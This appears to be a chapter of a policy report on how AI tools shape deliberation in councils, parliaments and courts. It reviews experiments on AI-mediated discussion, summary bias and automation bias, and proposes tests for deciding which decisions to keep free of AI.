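Deliberation is of limited use if people only talk with those who already agree with them. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, tested whether AI could help. They put 711 US residents into 80 online sessions, each on a controversial topic that divided its members as evenly as possible. In each of four rounds, people chatted in groups of three or four for three minutes, then stayed, moved to another group or started a new one.

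In some sessions, nobody had AI help. In others, the model GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the writer's own opinion, with instructions to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". In a third set, the suggestions also took account of the other members' opinions and were meant to find common ground.

Huq and colleagues measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. A score of 1 would mean that people met only those who agreed with them, and a score near 0 would mean that they mixed at random. The score fell by 0.135 over the four rounds with the common-ground suggestions, but held steady or rose slightly without AI. The one-sided suggestions did not change the score significantly, although the groups' average opinions drifted apart faster than they did without AI.

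Only 6.4% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the mixing came from people choosing to talk with different people. Conversations usually became less friendly as groups became more diverse, but the common-ground suggestions weakened that tendency. This effect is different in kind from the opinion shifts in the writing experiments, and it is more welcome.

People could in principle do the same without AI. To test this, the team ran another 20 sessions in May 2026 in which participants saw only a written reminder to acknowledge others' points and find common ground. The reminder had no detectable effect on segregation. However, these sessions took place most of a year after the others, so the comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment.

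Although the tone was friendlier, people wrote fewer messages of their own when they had the common-ground suggestions, and 37% of messages came from the AI. Across both kinds of help, people made no changes to 96% of the suggestions they used. Strangers in a twelve-minute discussion may not mind this, but a councillor who later learned that software had written a colleague's conciliatory message might trust that colleague less.

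### Summaries and public consultations

When thousands of people respond to a consultation, someone has to condense what they wrote. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests how well 18 language models do this. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the US on ten questions, asked others to rate AI summaries of them, and trained a small model to predict those ratings. They used this small model to judge the language models' summaries.

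For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers gathered 1,000 new opinions each and asked the writers whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. Every model represented these self-described minorities less well than it represented everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for the other question. A gap of 0.08 is fairly large, because the best and worst of the 18 models differed by less than 0.1 in overall quality. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions that were unusual in content, and most models represented those less well too. For people picked at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002.

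The judging model's ratings correlated only moderately with those of human raters, at about 0.48. The test also didn't include summaries written by people, so it can't show that a clerk would be fairer to minorities. The summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100 opinions to work with, which casts some doubt on the promise of mass participation. Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine on groups of no more than five and discuss larger groups only as a theoretical possibility.

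Minorities did better with the Habermas Machine, probably because they could criticise its statements. They made up 29% of the members on average, and the first statements gave their views almost exactly that weight. In the statements revised after members' criticism, the figure rose to 36%. A parliament that used AI to summarise its debates would usually have no such round of corrections. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that the standard measures of summary quality do not capture whose speeches a summary leaves out, so a small party could not tell from a high score whether the tool tends to omit its members' speeches.

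Field trials have had more mixed results. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) reports on two meetings in Ravensthorpe, in northern England, where 29 residents proposed local climate measures. Fourteen worked without AI. A week later, the other fifteen could question a chatbot that drew on scientific and council documents, with facilitators typing the questions and reading out the answers. Two council officers and a researcher, who didn't know which meeting had produced each proposal, scored the AI-assisted ones about 37% higher on average.

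The AI-assisted group produced fewer proposals, 18 instead of 24, because consulting the chatbot slowed the discussion. Both groups had some proposals that scored 7 or more out of 10. The difference was largely that the AI-assisted group had hardly any very weak ones, so a council that acts only on the best few ideas would gain less than the 37% suggests. The facilitators also had another week's experience by the second meeting, and Spaiser and colleagues describe no random assignment. Some residents rated their own knowledge of climate change lower after using the chatbot, and the facilitators worried that people would trust their own experience less. In one answer, the chatbot described Ravensthorpe as a suburb and then as a rural area, a mistake the people in the room were well placed to spot.

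*How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, describes a stronger design. In spring 2026, their experiment randomly assigned about 400 Finnish students to conditions that separately varied whether AI helped them learn about the topic and whether it helped combine their views.

A much larger trial took place in the London borough of Camden, where more than 1,500 residents discussed social care online between September 2025 and March 2026. It was part of a €1 million project to find out whether AI tools can help many more citizens deliberate, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) reports that 59% of those in the first phase had never taken part in a council decision before. The council credits much of this to outreach through local voluntary groups, and still prefers meetings held at least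 partly in person. Staff did much of the condensing, such as merging 142 suggested actions into 71. At the end, a panel of 30 residents could amend the final text before voting on it, and Camden Council reports 83% to 97% support for each part. The trial shows that this kind of consultation can work, but not how much AI contributed to its success.

Involving AI may also keep some people away. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, described tasks such as summarising arguments or checking facts to 1,850 Germans, who were randomly told that either humans or AI would do them. 47% were willing to take part if humans did the tasks, compared with 40% if AI did. The drop was larger among people who saw more risks in AI, and education and income do not closely predict who those people are. An assembly could therefore meet all its quotas for age, class and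 region and still have too few AI sceptics. These respondents had only read about AI. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments used it and often preferred its work, but they had already agreed to take part.

### Human intermediaries

In an AI-free channel, other people would still influence what members learn. An officer decides what goes into the budget report, lobbyists supply arguments and draft amendments, and party managers tell members how to vote. Their interests or habits affect what members see. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese makes part of this argument when he compares algorithms with the flawed human procedures they would replace, rather than with an ideal. The Habermas Machine experiments provide a little direct evidence for it, because outside raters thought human mediators' statements were more likely than the AI's to reflect the writer's own opinion.

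One answer is that there are many different human intermediaries, while a single model may serve thousands of institutions. Suppose 100 councils each rely on a finance officer whose estimate of the savings from closing a library is typically off by 10%, in either direction. The mistakes mostly cancel out, so the average of the 100 estimates is typically off by only about 1%. Now suppose they all switch to one model whose estimates are always 3% too high. Most councils get a better estimate than before, but the average is now off by 3%.

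This calculation assumes that the officers' mistakes are unrelated. In reality they take similar courses, read the same guidance and hear from the same lobbyists. If e is the typical error of one officer, r the correlation between any two officers' errors and n the number of councils, then:

typical average error = e × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 human intermediaries each have a typical error of 10%, a correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises the error of their average from 1% to about 3.3%, slightly worse than the model's. The case for human variety therefore depends on how independent human intermediaries are, and party managers and well-funded lobbies work hard to make them less independent.

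The evidence that AI models resemble each other is better. All 18 models in the summary test gave less room to self-described minorities, and the nine that Tsirtsis and colleagues examined mostly biased posts in the same direction. Buying from several suppliers would therefore restore only some of the lost variety.

Human intermediaries are also easier to question. A councillor can ask a lobbyist where her pay comes from, then call someone from the other side. A chatbot will answer questions about itself too, but its stated views are a poor guide to how it edits, as the posts about atheism showed. Researchers can, however, measure a model's bias by running it on thousands of texts, which isn't possible with a finance officer. A supplier can also correct a fault for every council at once, although it can introduce a new one just as quickly.

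In practice, AI has mostly been used alongside human intermediaries rather than in place of them. In Ravensthorpe, one person chose the documents for the chatbot and another typed the questions. A council that adopts such a tool still has its officers, lobbyists and party managers, and it also takes on any bias in the tool.

### Conditions behind the gains

The clearest gains come from experiments in which people had a good deal of control over the AI. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments knew that an algorithm wrote the statements. They wrote their own opinions before seeing any AI text, which avoids the problem of AI suggestions arriving before people have worked out what they think. The machine's one fixed task was to combine the opinions it received, and researchers chose and checked the questions. It did not supply facts, select speakers or recommend a decision.

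Participants could also reject what the AI wrote. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first one between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have done so only because they had put more work into it, so the team had another 245 people write criticisms and then showed them some statements that took the criticisms into account and some that ignored them. Groups ranked the responsive statements higher.

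However, nothing depended on the outcome. In a real budget vote, a councillor who knew that the machine responded to criticism would have a reason to exaggerate hers, and party managers could tell their members what to write. For an evening's discussion of the library, a council could still meet most of the other conditions. Meeting them for the filter on the councillor's inbox would be much harder, because the residents whose letters it ranked 31st or lower do not know that it exists.

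## Choosing which decisions to keep free of AI

A council that can't control every AI tool its members use has to decide where it most needs to do without them. Its five main options differ in how well they serve as a fallback, as practice and as a baseline for judging AI-assisted decisions.

| Option | What speaks for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude AI from the whole institution | One simple rule, and everyone stays in practice | People use AI anyway, and the institution loses real benefits |
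| Reserve certain decisions | Protects a decision from the first document to the vote | Someone has to draw up the list and defend it |
| Reserve certain stages | Covers every decision cheaply | Influence from earlier stages carries over |
| Run an AI-free channel in parallel on a sample | Can reveal whether AI changes outcomes | Needs many similar decisions |
| Keep an AI-free channel for emergencies | Disturbs normal work least | A gradual change never triggers it |

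Most existing rules keep one stage of a decision free of AI, usually the final vote or signature. The councillors' hour of debate was also free of AI, but in the opinion model it reversed less than a third of the shift that AI-mediated messages had already caused.

An emergency channel works for a cyberattack or a supplier's collapse, because everyone can tell when to switch to it. Gradual disempowerment has no such clear moment, because each new use of AI looks like a small improvement. An institution could lose most of its independent judgement without ever seeing a reason to open the channel.

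A parallel channel is the only option designed for measurement. Suppose a benefits agency picks claims at random and has two panels decide each one separately, one with AI and one without. Because people disagree even without AI, the agency also needs a comparison set of claims decided by two AI-free panels. If the AI-free panels disagree with each other on 15% of claims and with the AI-assisted panels on 25%, the agency would need about 250 claims in each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large agency could collect those 500 claims in weeks. A parliament that passes 50 laws a year would need ten years to reach 500 laws, even if it debated every law twice, and the AI models it used would change in that time.

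### The case for excluding AI altogether

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make the strongest argument for excluding AI entirely. They call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the press. They attribute the harm to how people use AI when it works as designed, so making it more accurate would not address their objection.

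The first argument is that AI erodes expertise. Institutions pass on know-how when one employee takes over from another and adapts what she has learned. An institution is worse off even when an AI system does the job well, because nobody learns to do it. If the system does the job badly, somebody has to find and repair the mistakes.

AI also removes chances for people to question a rule. When an insurer uses an AI filter to decide which medical bills to pay, the patient learns that her costs have gone up but not whether there was a good reason. She can't see the rule, so she can't contest it, and no employee has to apply it and wonder whether it is fair. Hartzog and Silbey add that institutions often depend on people who risk their jobs by objecting, whereas an AI system has nothing at stake.

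Their last criticism is that AI isolates people, as when a clerk asks a chatbot about procedure instead of asking a colleague. In a survey they cite about "workslop", AI output that makes more work for whoever receives it, about half the recipients thought less of the sender's ability, and 42% found the sender less trustworthy.

None of this rules out careful, partial use of AI. Other scholars have proposed allowing it in public bodies where a named person stays accountable, staff can check that the system works, and its use does not damage the body's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that such conditions weaken wherever people are under pressure to save money or finish quickly, and that nobody can be expected to resist shortcuts forever. This favours a complete ban, since an institution that allows some AI has to defend its boundary again each time a new tool arrives.

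Hartzog and Silbey don't go that far. They call for "bright-line rules" and outright bans on particular practices, such as facial recognition surveillance, and they accept that removing AI would not necessarily fix weak institutions. Their evidence is mostly about individuals and how the technology works, and they do not measure the decline of any institution. Some of their claims have dated quickly, including that AI rarely produces original ideas. But their argument about expertise becomes stronger as models improve, because a better tool leaves people with less reason to learn the work.

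In the abstract of his response, which Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* reprints, Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, objects that Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with ideal institutions. Real courts are slow and expensive, and a person who can't afford a lawyer may have to choose between imperfect AI help and none. Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, suggests that the two sides disagree about method. Perlman wants to weigh costs against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey can be read as asking for precaution because they think the damage would be catastrophic and permanent.

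Precaution is reasonable when the damage could be permanent, but a ban has its own risks. A parliament without AI might do a poor job of scrutinising a government that uses AI to draft its bills and defend its figures. A ban would also remove smaller benefits, and the residents who wrote to the council in Bengali would have to wait for a translator.

A total ban would probably not hold anyway. Unapproved AI use is already widespread in parliaments, and search engines put an AI answer at the top of the page whether or not a member wants one. Hartzog and Silbey's point about willpower counts against a total ban, because people who can't resist shortcuts under a partial rule are unlikely to resist them under a total one, and they would have more reason to hide what they do. A dozen councillors could give up their phones for a few days while they work on one decision, but they could hardly do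 so for a four-year term.

Reserving certain decisions is therefore the most promising option for a parliament or council, although it is difficult to choose which ones. For bodies that decide thousands of similar cases, the most promising option is parallel samples.

### Five tests

Whether an institution can reverse a decision matters because many safeguards rely on someone noticing a mistake afterwards and correcting it. Two proposals about the same library can differ in this respect. A council that shortens the library's hours can restore them next year, but it can't undo closing the library and selling the building. Some decisions also become harder to reverse over time. An agency that replaces its caseworkers with AI may keep the legal right to hire them back, but after five years few of them will remember the work.

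The fact that a decision is permanent is not enough reason to exclude AI from it. If AI makes decisions more accurate, an institution should want its help most with decisions that can never be undone. To justify an AI-free channel, there must be some further reason to distrust AI on that particular decision.

One such reason is that the decision determines how much power AI systems will have. Judges step aside from cases in which they have a stake, even if they believe they could be fair. A similar rule makes sense for an AI model, even if it has no interests of its own, because the company that sells it has a stake in the decision. Any bias would also reinforce itself. In simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues, opinion moved further towards the model's position when more people used the model, so a law that expands the use of AI could strengthen AI's influence on the next such law. Legislators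 who avoid AI altogether may understand it poorly and regulate it badly, but they can still use it freely for other work and hear from people who build it.

Another reason for distrust is that a single model's error might reach many institutions at once. Suppose 100 councils are considering library closures, and each finance officer independently has a 5% chance of overlooking the option of sharing a building with a school. On average, five councils will miss it, and the chance that all 100 will is practically zero. If they all rely on one model that has a 5% chance of overlooking the option for every council, the average is still five, but the chance that all 100 miss it rises to 5%. A shared error is also harder to notice, because no council looks different from its neighbours. This test doesn't require all 100 to give up AI, since even ten councils deciding without it would give the others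 something to compare with.

The third possible reason is that a decision's authority may depend on people having made it. A bridge inspection is useful if it is correct, whoever or whatever carried it out, but a defendant in a jury trial has a claim to be judged by other people, which a more accurate machine would not satisfy. Elections and constitutional changes are like jury trials in this respect. It is less clear how much human involvement this authority needs. Many people might accept a law that AI helped to draft as long as elected legislators understood it and voted for it.

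Sorota, in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, worries that democracies have already prepared people to hand decisions to AI. Citizens vote every few years and leave daily decisions to officials, so leaving them to AI may seem a small further step. But voters can't remove a model that officials of every party consult as easily as they can remove an official.

Finally, the decision has to be able to wait. People working without AI need longer to find and read the material, so the channel is useless for a choice that someone must make within the hour. This test is easy to abuse, because a government that dislikes scrutiny can declare almost anything urgent. An institution could require a separate vote to confirm the urgency. Decisions that can't wait need people who have practised for them in advance, which is a matter for emergency planning.

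A simple way to combine the tests is to reserve a decision if it can wait, it would be hard to reverse, and at least one of the three reasons to distrust AI applies. The list of reserved decisions determines how much power AI has, so members should draw it up without AI and settle it in advance. If officials choose case by case, fewer decisions may seem important enough to reserve as people get used to the tools.

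### The Krell amendment

Few existing rules select decisions in this way. Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a state constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would apply to every law the state makes. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), it would prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in the legislative process. The amendment would need approval from two thirds of each chamber and then from the voters. Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill partly because it requires a public vote, and she hopes it will make voters discuss what role AI should have.

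Legislators could still use AI for research, and Krell praises it for compiling, comparing and summarising laws. But a law would be invalid if AI had replaced human decision-making in creating it. She does not explain how anyone would show that AI had done so.

It would be difficult to verify that a legislator had exercised her own judgement. In 2024 Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes. Suppose a California legislator did the same, read the result, agreed with it and introduced it. Her chat history could prove where the words came from, but not whether the judgement was hers. She might not know herself, since the writers Bhat and colleagues studied felt fully in control even when their topics came from the AI's suggestions.

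The penalty would also give anyone who disliked a law a reason to demand its sponsor's chat records and ask a court to strike it down. Many US courts have traditionally accepted a bill that the legislature certifies as properly passed, without examining how its members made up their minds. If California judges did the same, the amendment would rarely have any effect, but if they began examining legislators' decisions, they could put laws at risk years after people had come to rely on them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such rules need precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom".

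Lobbyists also complicate matters because they often write bills that members adopt with few changes. The amendment, as Krell describes it, targets AI, so a bill that a trade association wrote by hand would presumably survive. It is unclear whether a bill that the association wrote with a chatbot would survive too.

A rule about procedure would be easier to apply. The constitution could list a few kinds of law and require human staff to research and draft them and members to debate them, under conditions that the legislature records at the time. A court could then check whether the legislature had followed these steps, without guessing what anyone was thinking. This would give up Krell's aim of covering every law, but it would protect the listed ones from the research stage onward. Her version lets AI do research and write summaries, which can influence members well before drafting starts.

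### A president asks a chatbot

A dispute in South Korea two months earlier centred on the line between research and judgement. In October 2026, the head of the country's new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency attended a cabinet meeting. Opposition politicians objected that the agency should keep its distance because it might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers. President Lee Jae Myung replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini". *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Google's chatbot had told him the objection contradicted the Government Organization Act, which places the agency under the president's authority.

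His opponents then asked Gemini too. One reported a warning that attendance could make the agency's independence look compromised. Another told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. A third accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Lee Jun-seok, an opposition lawmaker, asked why the country shouldn't simply replace the president with Gemini. The president's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked AI how to govern.

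The answers don't necessarily contradict each other, because a law can put an agency under the president even if his closeness to it damages public trust. The politicians disagreed about which of these considerations should decide the matter. Each made that political choice before Gemini answered, by asking it the question that suited his or her side.

Gemini apparently did not make the decision either. Yi notes that Lee had been calling for such attendance since January, so an AI-free channel for the decision might have led to the same outcome. AI supplied the public justification. Whether a statute settles an argument about independence is a question of interpretation, even though *checking facts about the law* sounds like the research that Krell would allow. *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026), a report in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, describes the objection that a private company's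 AI had replaced an official legal review.

Lee was at least open about using AI, and he suffered for it. Han (2026), in *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*, contrasts him with Donald Trump, who said in September that he uses AI but didn't want to say how. Politicians who saw what happened to Lee may conclude that it is safer to say nothing. That is a problem for any rule that relies on people to declare their own AI use, including one that would void their laws if they declared it.

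### Courts, parliaments and armies

Courts have written some of the most detailed rules. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of India released its draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) for public comment. The draft forbids courts to reach any outcome "through Algorithmic Decision-Making alone" (quoted in The Pioneer, *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts*, 2026). AI may not sentence anyone, score a defendant's risk of reoffending, or assess whether someone should get bail or whether a witness is credible. rawveg (2026), in *Fifty-Seven Million Cases*, points out that no authority could relax these prohibitions, which is unusually strict.

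The bail rule does well on the test of shared error. If every court in India used one scoring tool, a fault in it would affect defendants across the country, and no court's results would stand out. The rule about outcomes is weaker because of the word "alone". A judge could read an AI summary of the evidence, rely on precedents AI had found and edit a draft AI had written, and the outcome would still not rest on AI alone. According to Bar and Bench's *Lawyers can use AI if...Supreme Court releases draft regulations*, the draft regulations permit AI for legal research, drafting and translation, but lawyers who use it to prepare their pleadings must tell the court.

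The draft also lets AI help decide the order in which courts deal with cases. Indian courts have a backlog of more than 56 million cases, so a low place in the queue can add years to someone's wait, even though ordering cases looks like an administrative task.

The High Court of the Indian state of Kerala was stricter in one respect. Its 2025 policy for the state's lower courts bars judges from using AI at all to reach a finding or judgment, not only from relying on it alone. Courts must also keep a record of each use of an AI tool. In England and Wales, the judiciary's 2025 guidance divides the work differently from India's draft, listing summarising long texts as a potentially useful task for AI but recommending against using it for legal research or analysis. The guidance mainly addresses the risk that chatbots invent cases and reason poorly. That risk will fade as the tools improve, but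 a summary will still affect which parts of a long document the judge notices.

Guidance for parliaments likewise concentrates on particular steps. POPVOX Foundation's framework reserves voting, signing and authenticating the record for humans, and Chile's Chamber of Deputies labels documents. Rey adds the example of Mauritius, whose National Assembly agreed its rules before introducing any AI, then built a tool that answers from the parliament's own records. The tool should reduce shadow AI, since it gives staff less reason to use outside chatbots. But as Rey describes them, none of these three approaches names a kind of decision that members must work out without AI from start to finish.

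One military agreement does single out a decision by its subject. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they did not say what control would require.

An officer who spends ten seconds approving a target that AI has chosen is involved in the decision, but whether he controls it depends on what else he knows. Hartzog and Silbey mention Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 declined to pass on a computer's false warning that American missiles were on their way. Petrov doubted the warning partly because it showed only a handful of missiles, and he already expected a real attack to involve many more.

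A decision to launch nuclear weapons is irreversible, but it may have to be made in minutes, so under the tests it would not go to a slow AI-free channel. A second source of evidence that doesn't pass through the same AI system would help, along with officers who have practised using it.

### Sorting eight decisions

Applying the tests to an imaginary national parliament shows how much they exclude. Suppose it faces these eight decisions in one year:

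| Decision | Can wait? | Hard to reverse? | Sets AI's power? | Shared error? | Authority rests on people? | Reserve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the time between elections | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Let agencies decide benefit claims by AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a supreme court judge for 15 years | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send troops to evacuate an embassy | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
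| Pass the annual budget | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copy a safety standard that neighbours are adopting | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Renew the contract for parliament's AI assistant | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Correct cross-references in the tax code | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

The case for keeping AI out is strongest for the law on benefit claims. The law would transfer decisions about people's incomes to AI, and agencies would lose the staff who know how to make them. Several other countries are assumed to be debating similar laws at the same time, so one model's blind spot could affect all of them. Members would need to hear directly from caseworkers and claimants and read at least some of the evidence in full.

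The longer gap between elections qualifies for a different reason. AI might give excellent advice on it, but the change would weaken voters' control over the members deciding it, and voters could fairly expect those members to have thought it through themselves. The judge's appointment qualifies more narrowly, because parliament can't easily remove her for 15 years and she will exercise power over people in its name. If the parliament found three reserved decisions too many, this would be the one to drop, perhaps with a rule that members read her past judgments themselves.

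Some of the other answers are debatable. A budget lasts only a year, but some cuts may close services that never reopen, and members could treat those cuts as separate decisions. The contract renewal fails the "Hard to reverse?" test because parliament can switch supplier when the contract expires. If the assistant has absorbed years of parliament's records and habits by then, switching will be much harder, and the answer should change to yes. Letting the assistant write its own evaluation would be foolish even under a short contract.

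The result also depends on how the parliament combines the tests. If it dropped the requirement that a decision be hard to reverse, the budget, the safety standard and the contract would also be kept free of AI, bringing the total to six of the eight decisions. If it kept that requirement but asked for at least two reasons to distrust AI, only the law on benefit claims would remain. Most important votes in a parliament pass the test of authority, so it does little to narrow the list. It would narrow the list more in a government agency, where many decisions need only be correct.

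## Setting the boundary at each stage of a decision

In the imaginary parliament, the law that would let agencies use AI to decide benefit claims had the strongest case for protection. Suppose a committee of twelve takes this law from first proposal to published result. AI could enter the process at any of eight stages. For each stage, the table gives the strictest rule the committee could realistically keep and the loosest rule that would still do some good.

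| Stage | What AI commonly does | Strictest workable rule | Loosest workable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Ranks letters, flags topics, proposes options | Members write the question and list the options | AI may add options once members have written their list |
| Gathering evidence | Finds, ranks and summarises documents | Librarians find documents and members read them | AI may find documents, but members read them before any summary |
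| Public submissions | Sorts, merges and summarises them | People speak to the committee in person | Staff read a random sample, and AI may sort the rest |
| Discussion | Suggests replies, checks facts, sums up | No AI output enters the room | In a break, a clerk may ask AI a factual question, then read out both question and answer |
| Drafting | Writes and edits the text | A human drafter follows the committee's written instructions | AI may list possible errors in a finished draft |
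| Voting | Advises members how to vote | Members do not consult AI on the question before the vote | Members may consult it after recording a judgment, and must explain any change |
| Recording | Transcribes speech and writes minutes | A clerk writes the minutes | AI may transcribe the recording, and a clerk writes the minutes from it |
| Sending the result | Drafts, summarises and translates the announcement | Members write the reasons and people translate them | AI may translate, and someone who reads both languages checks |

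### What changes without AI

The wording of the agenda narrows the decision. "Should agencies use AI to decide claims?" is a yes-or-no question, so members are less likely to consider hiring more caseworkers than if they were asked "How should agencies clear the backlog?" If an AI system proposes the question, all twelve members see its version before they have thought of their own. Without AI, they may miss an option that a model would have suggested, such as a foreign scheme that lets claimants choose a human caseworker, but the loose rule recovers most of the benefit of such suggestions.

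At the evidence stage, members would read fewer documents but more of each one. If they use summaries, they should read them last. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products sold on Amazon, each with customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced people more when they saw it before the reviews than after, while the reviews had about the same influence either way. Choosing a product is very different from making law, so the finding may not apply to committees, but reading the original documents first would take them little extra effort.

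A tool that recommends an answer may also lead people to stop looking for evidence too early. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared such a tool with one built around testing hypotheses, in an experiment with 290 people. The recommendations lowered how much evidence people required before deciding, although overall performance was the same with both tools. Experts were as susceptible as novices. If the committee lets AI search for documents, it should not also ask AI what to conclude from them.

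The drawback of excluding AI from the discussion is that the committee would lose live suggestions like those that kept mixed groups friendlier in the experiment by Huq and colleagues, and would have to rely on a good chair instead. Under the loose rule, the clerk reads out the question as well as the answer because the way a question is put can steer the answer, as it did for both sides in the Korean dispute over Gemini.

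Without AI, drafting takes longer and more broken cross-references get through. A model that only lists possible errors could catch many of these broken references. It can't reverse the meaning of a clause without the drafter noticing, because she makes every change herself.

Minutes matter even after the vote is over because they will be evidence in the next decision. Software that only writes down what people said does not mediate in the sense used here. Many transcription products also tidy sentences and produce summaries, which does count as mediation.

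After the committee sends out the result, agencies turn the law into instructions for staff, and most of the public reads a summary. If the committee publishes only the full text, AI will probably write that summary. If the members also write a page themselves explaining their reasons, people can read that instead, though nobody can stop them from putting it through a chatbot.

### Judging before consulting AI

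Several of the loose rules require people to write something down before they see AI output. Experiments support this requirement, but they also show that it offers only limited protection.

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed people pictures of dark and light cells and asked them to diagnose an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. Some participants also saw a diagnosis from a supposed AI system, which was right about most pictures but always wrong about one type, in which the split was 40 to 60. People working alone rarely misjudged these pictures. In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who saw the AI's diagnosis made about three times as many errors on them as those who worked alone.

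In the second experiment, with 199 people, the researchers switched the AI off after 60 pictures. People who had used it kept making its errors more often than people who had never seen it. They also tended to follow its bias on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which there was no right answer.

The third experiment tested whether working alone first would protect people. Half of the 197 participants classified 40 pictures alone and then 40 with the AI, and the other half did the reverse. Working alone first gave no protection. Among those who did so, the error rate on the misleading pictures rose from 7% to 37% when they began using the AI, which matched the rate among people who had started with it. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

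A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), tested whether warnings help. In the last of its three experiments, with 243 people, errors again persisted after the AI was turned off. A general warning that AI can be biased made no significant difference while the AI was on. After it was turned off, however, people who had been warned did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI.

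| Experiment | Group | Errors with AI on | Errors with AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | AI first, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| 2023, second | Alone throughout | – | 5–6% |
| 2023, third | AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| 2023, third | Alone first, then AI | 37% | 7% |
| 2026, third | AI first, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 2026, third | AI first, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| 2026, third | Alone throughout | – | 4–6% |

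The percentages cover only the type of picture that the AI always got wrong. The task was artificial and, unlike a benefits law, had a correct answer that people could find by counting cells. Members might rely on AI more without such an answer, or less because they already hold firm political views.

Nobody in these experiments judged the same picture both alone and with AI. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested that more direct version of the rule in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge defendants from witness statements, and in one of three cases a supposed AI system contradicted the evidence. Of the 74 people who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 49 were right at first, but only 32 were right once they had seen it and could revise their answer. Of the 76 who saw the AI's assessment first, 26 were right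 after seeing it. The difference between 32 of 74 and 26 of 76 could be due to chance.

A first judgment is therefore valuable mainly as a record, because people may abandon it once they see the AI's answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that even pathology experts who had already made their own estimates gave the AI's figure almost as much weight as their own in their final estimates.

Judging first also makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In the two cases where the AI agreed with the evidence, 63% of those who had seen its assessment judged both correctly, compared with 35% of those who had not. A parliament that applied the rule to everything would lose a lot of good advice.

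The rule also doesn't protect people who use the same tool repeatedly. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of twelve faces and asked whether they looked more sad or more happy on average. Half the groups were sadder and half happier. Participants always answered before seeing the answer of an AI system that leaned towards "sad". Even so, the share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 51% to 61% over 300 groups. People paired with another person instead of the AI showed no such drift. In a separate task, an accurate algorithm made people's unaided estimates more accurate, so people learn from good advice in the same way. Participants underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them.

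The time available for a decision also matters. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to write a reasoned essay about a civic decision using a set of conflicting documents. Participants had a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, throughout or not at all. With 30 minutes, those who began alone wrote better essays and remembered the documents better than those who had the chatbot from the start. With only 10 minutes, the chatbot helped those who had it from the start. This fits the earlier test that a protected decision must be able to wait. If the committee gave its members only 10 minutes with the evidence, it might do better to let them use AI.

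Members should also be allowed to record "undecided" as their first judgment. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to judge 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Paying for correct answers raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%. If a form offers only yes or no, some members will invent an opinion and then feel obliged to defend it.

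The rule that best fits this evidence has each member write down a judgment and the main reason for it before consulting AI on the question, and has a clerk keep that record unchanged. Members then vote without consulting AI under the strict version, while the loose version lets them consult it but requires anyone who changes position to say why. The record should stay private until the vote, because a public commitment could make members too stubborn to deliberate. In the opinion model, people who give more weight to their starting opinion are harder for AI to shift but also harder for colleagues to persuade.

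### Members who have already used AI

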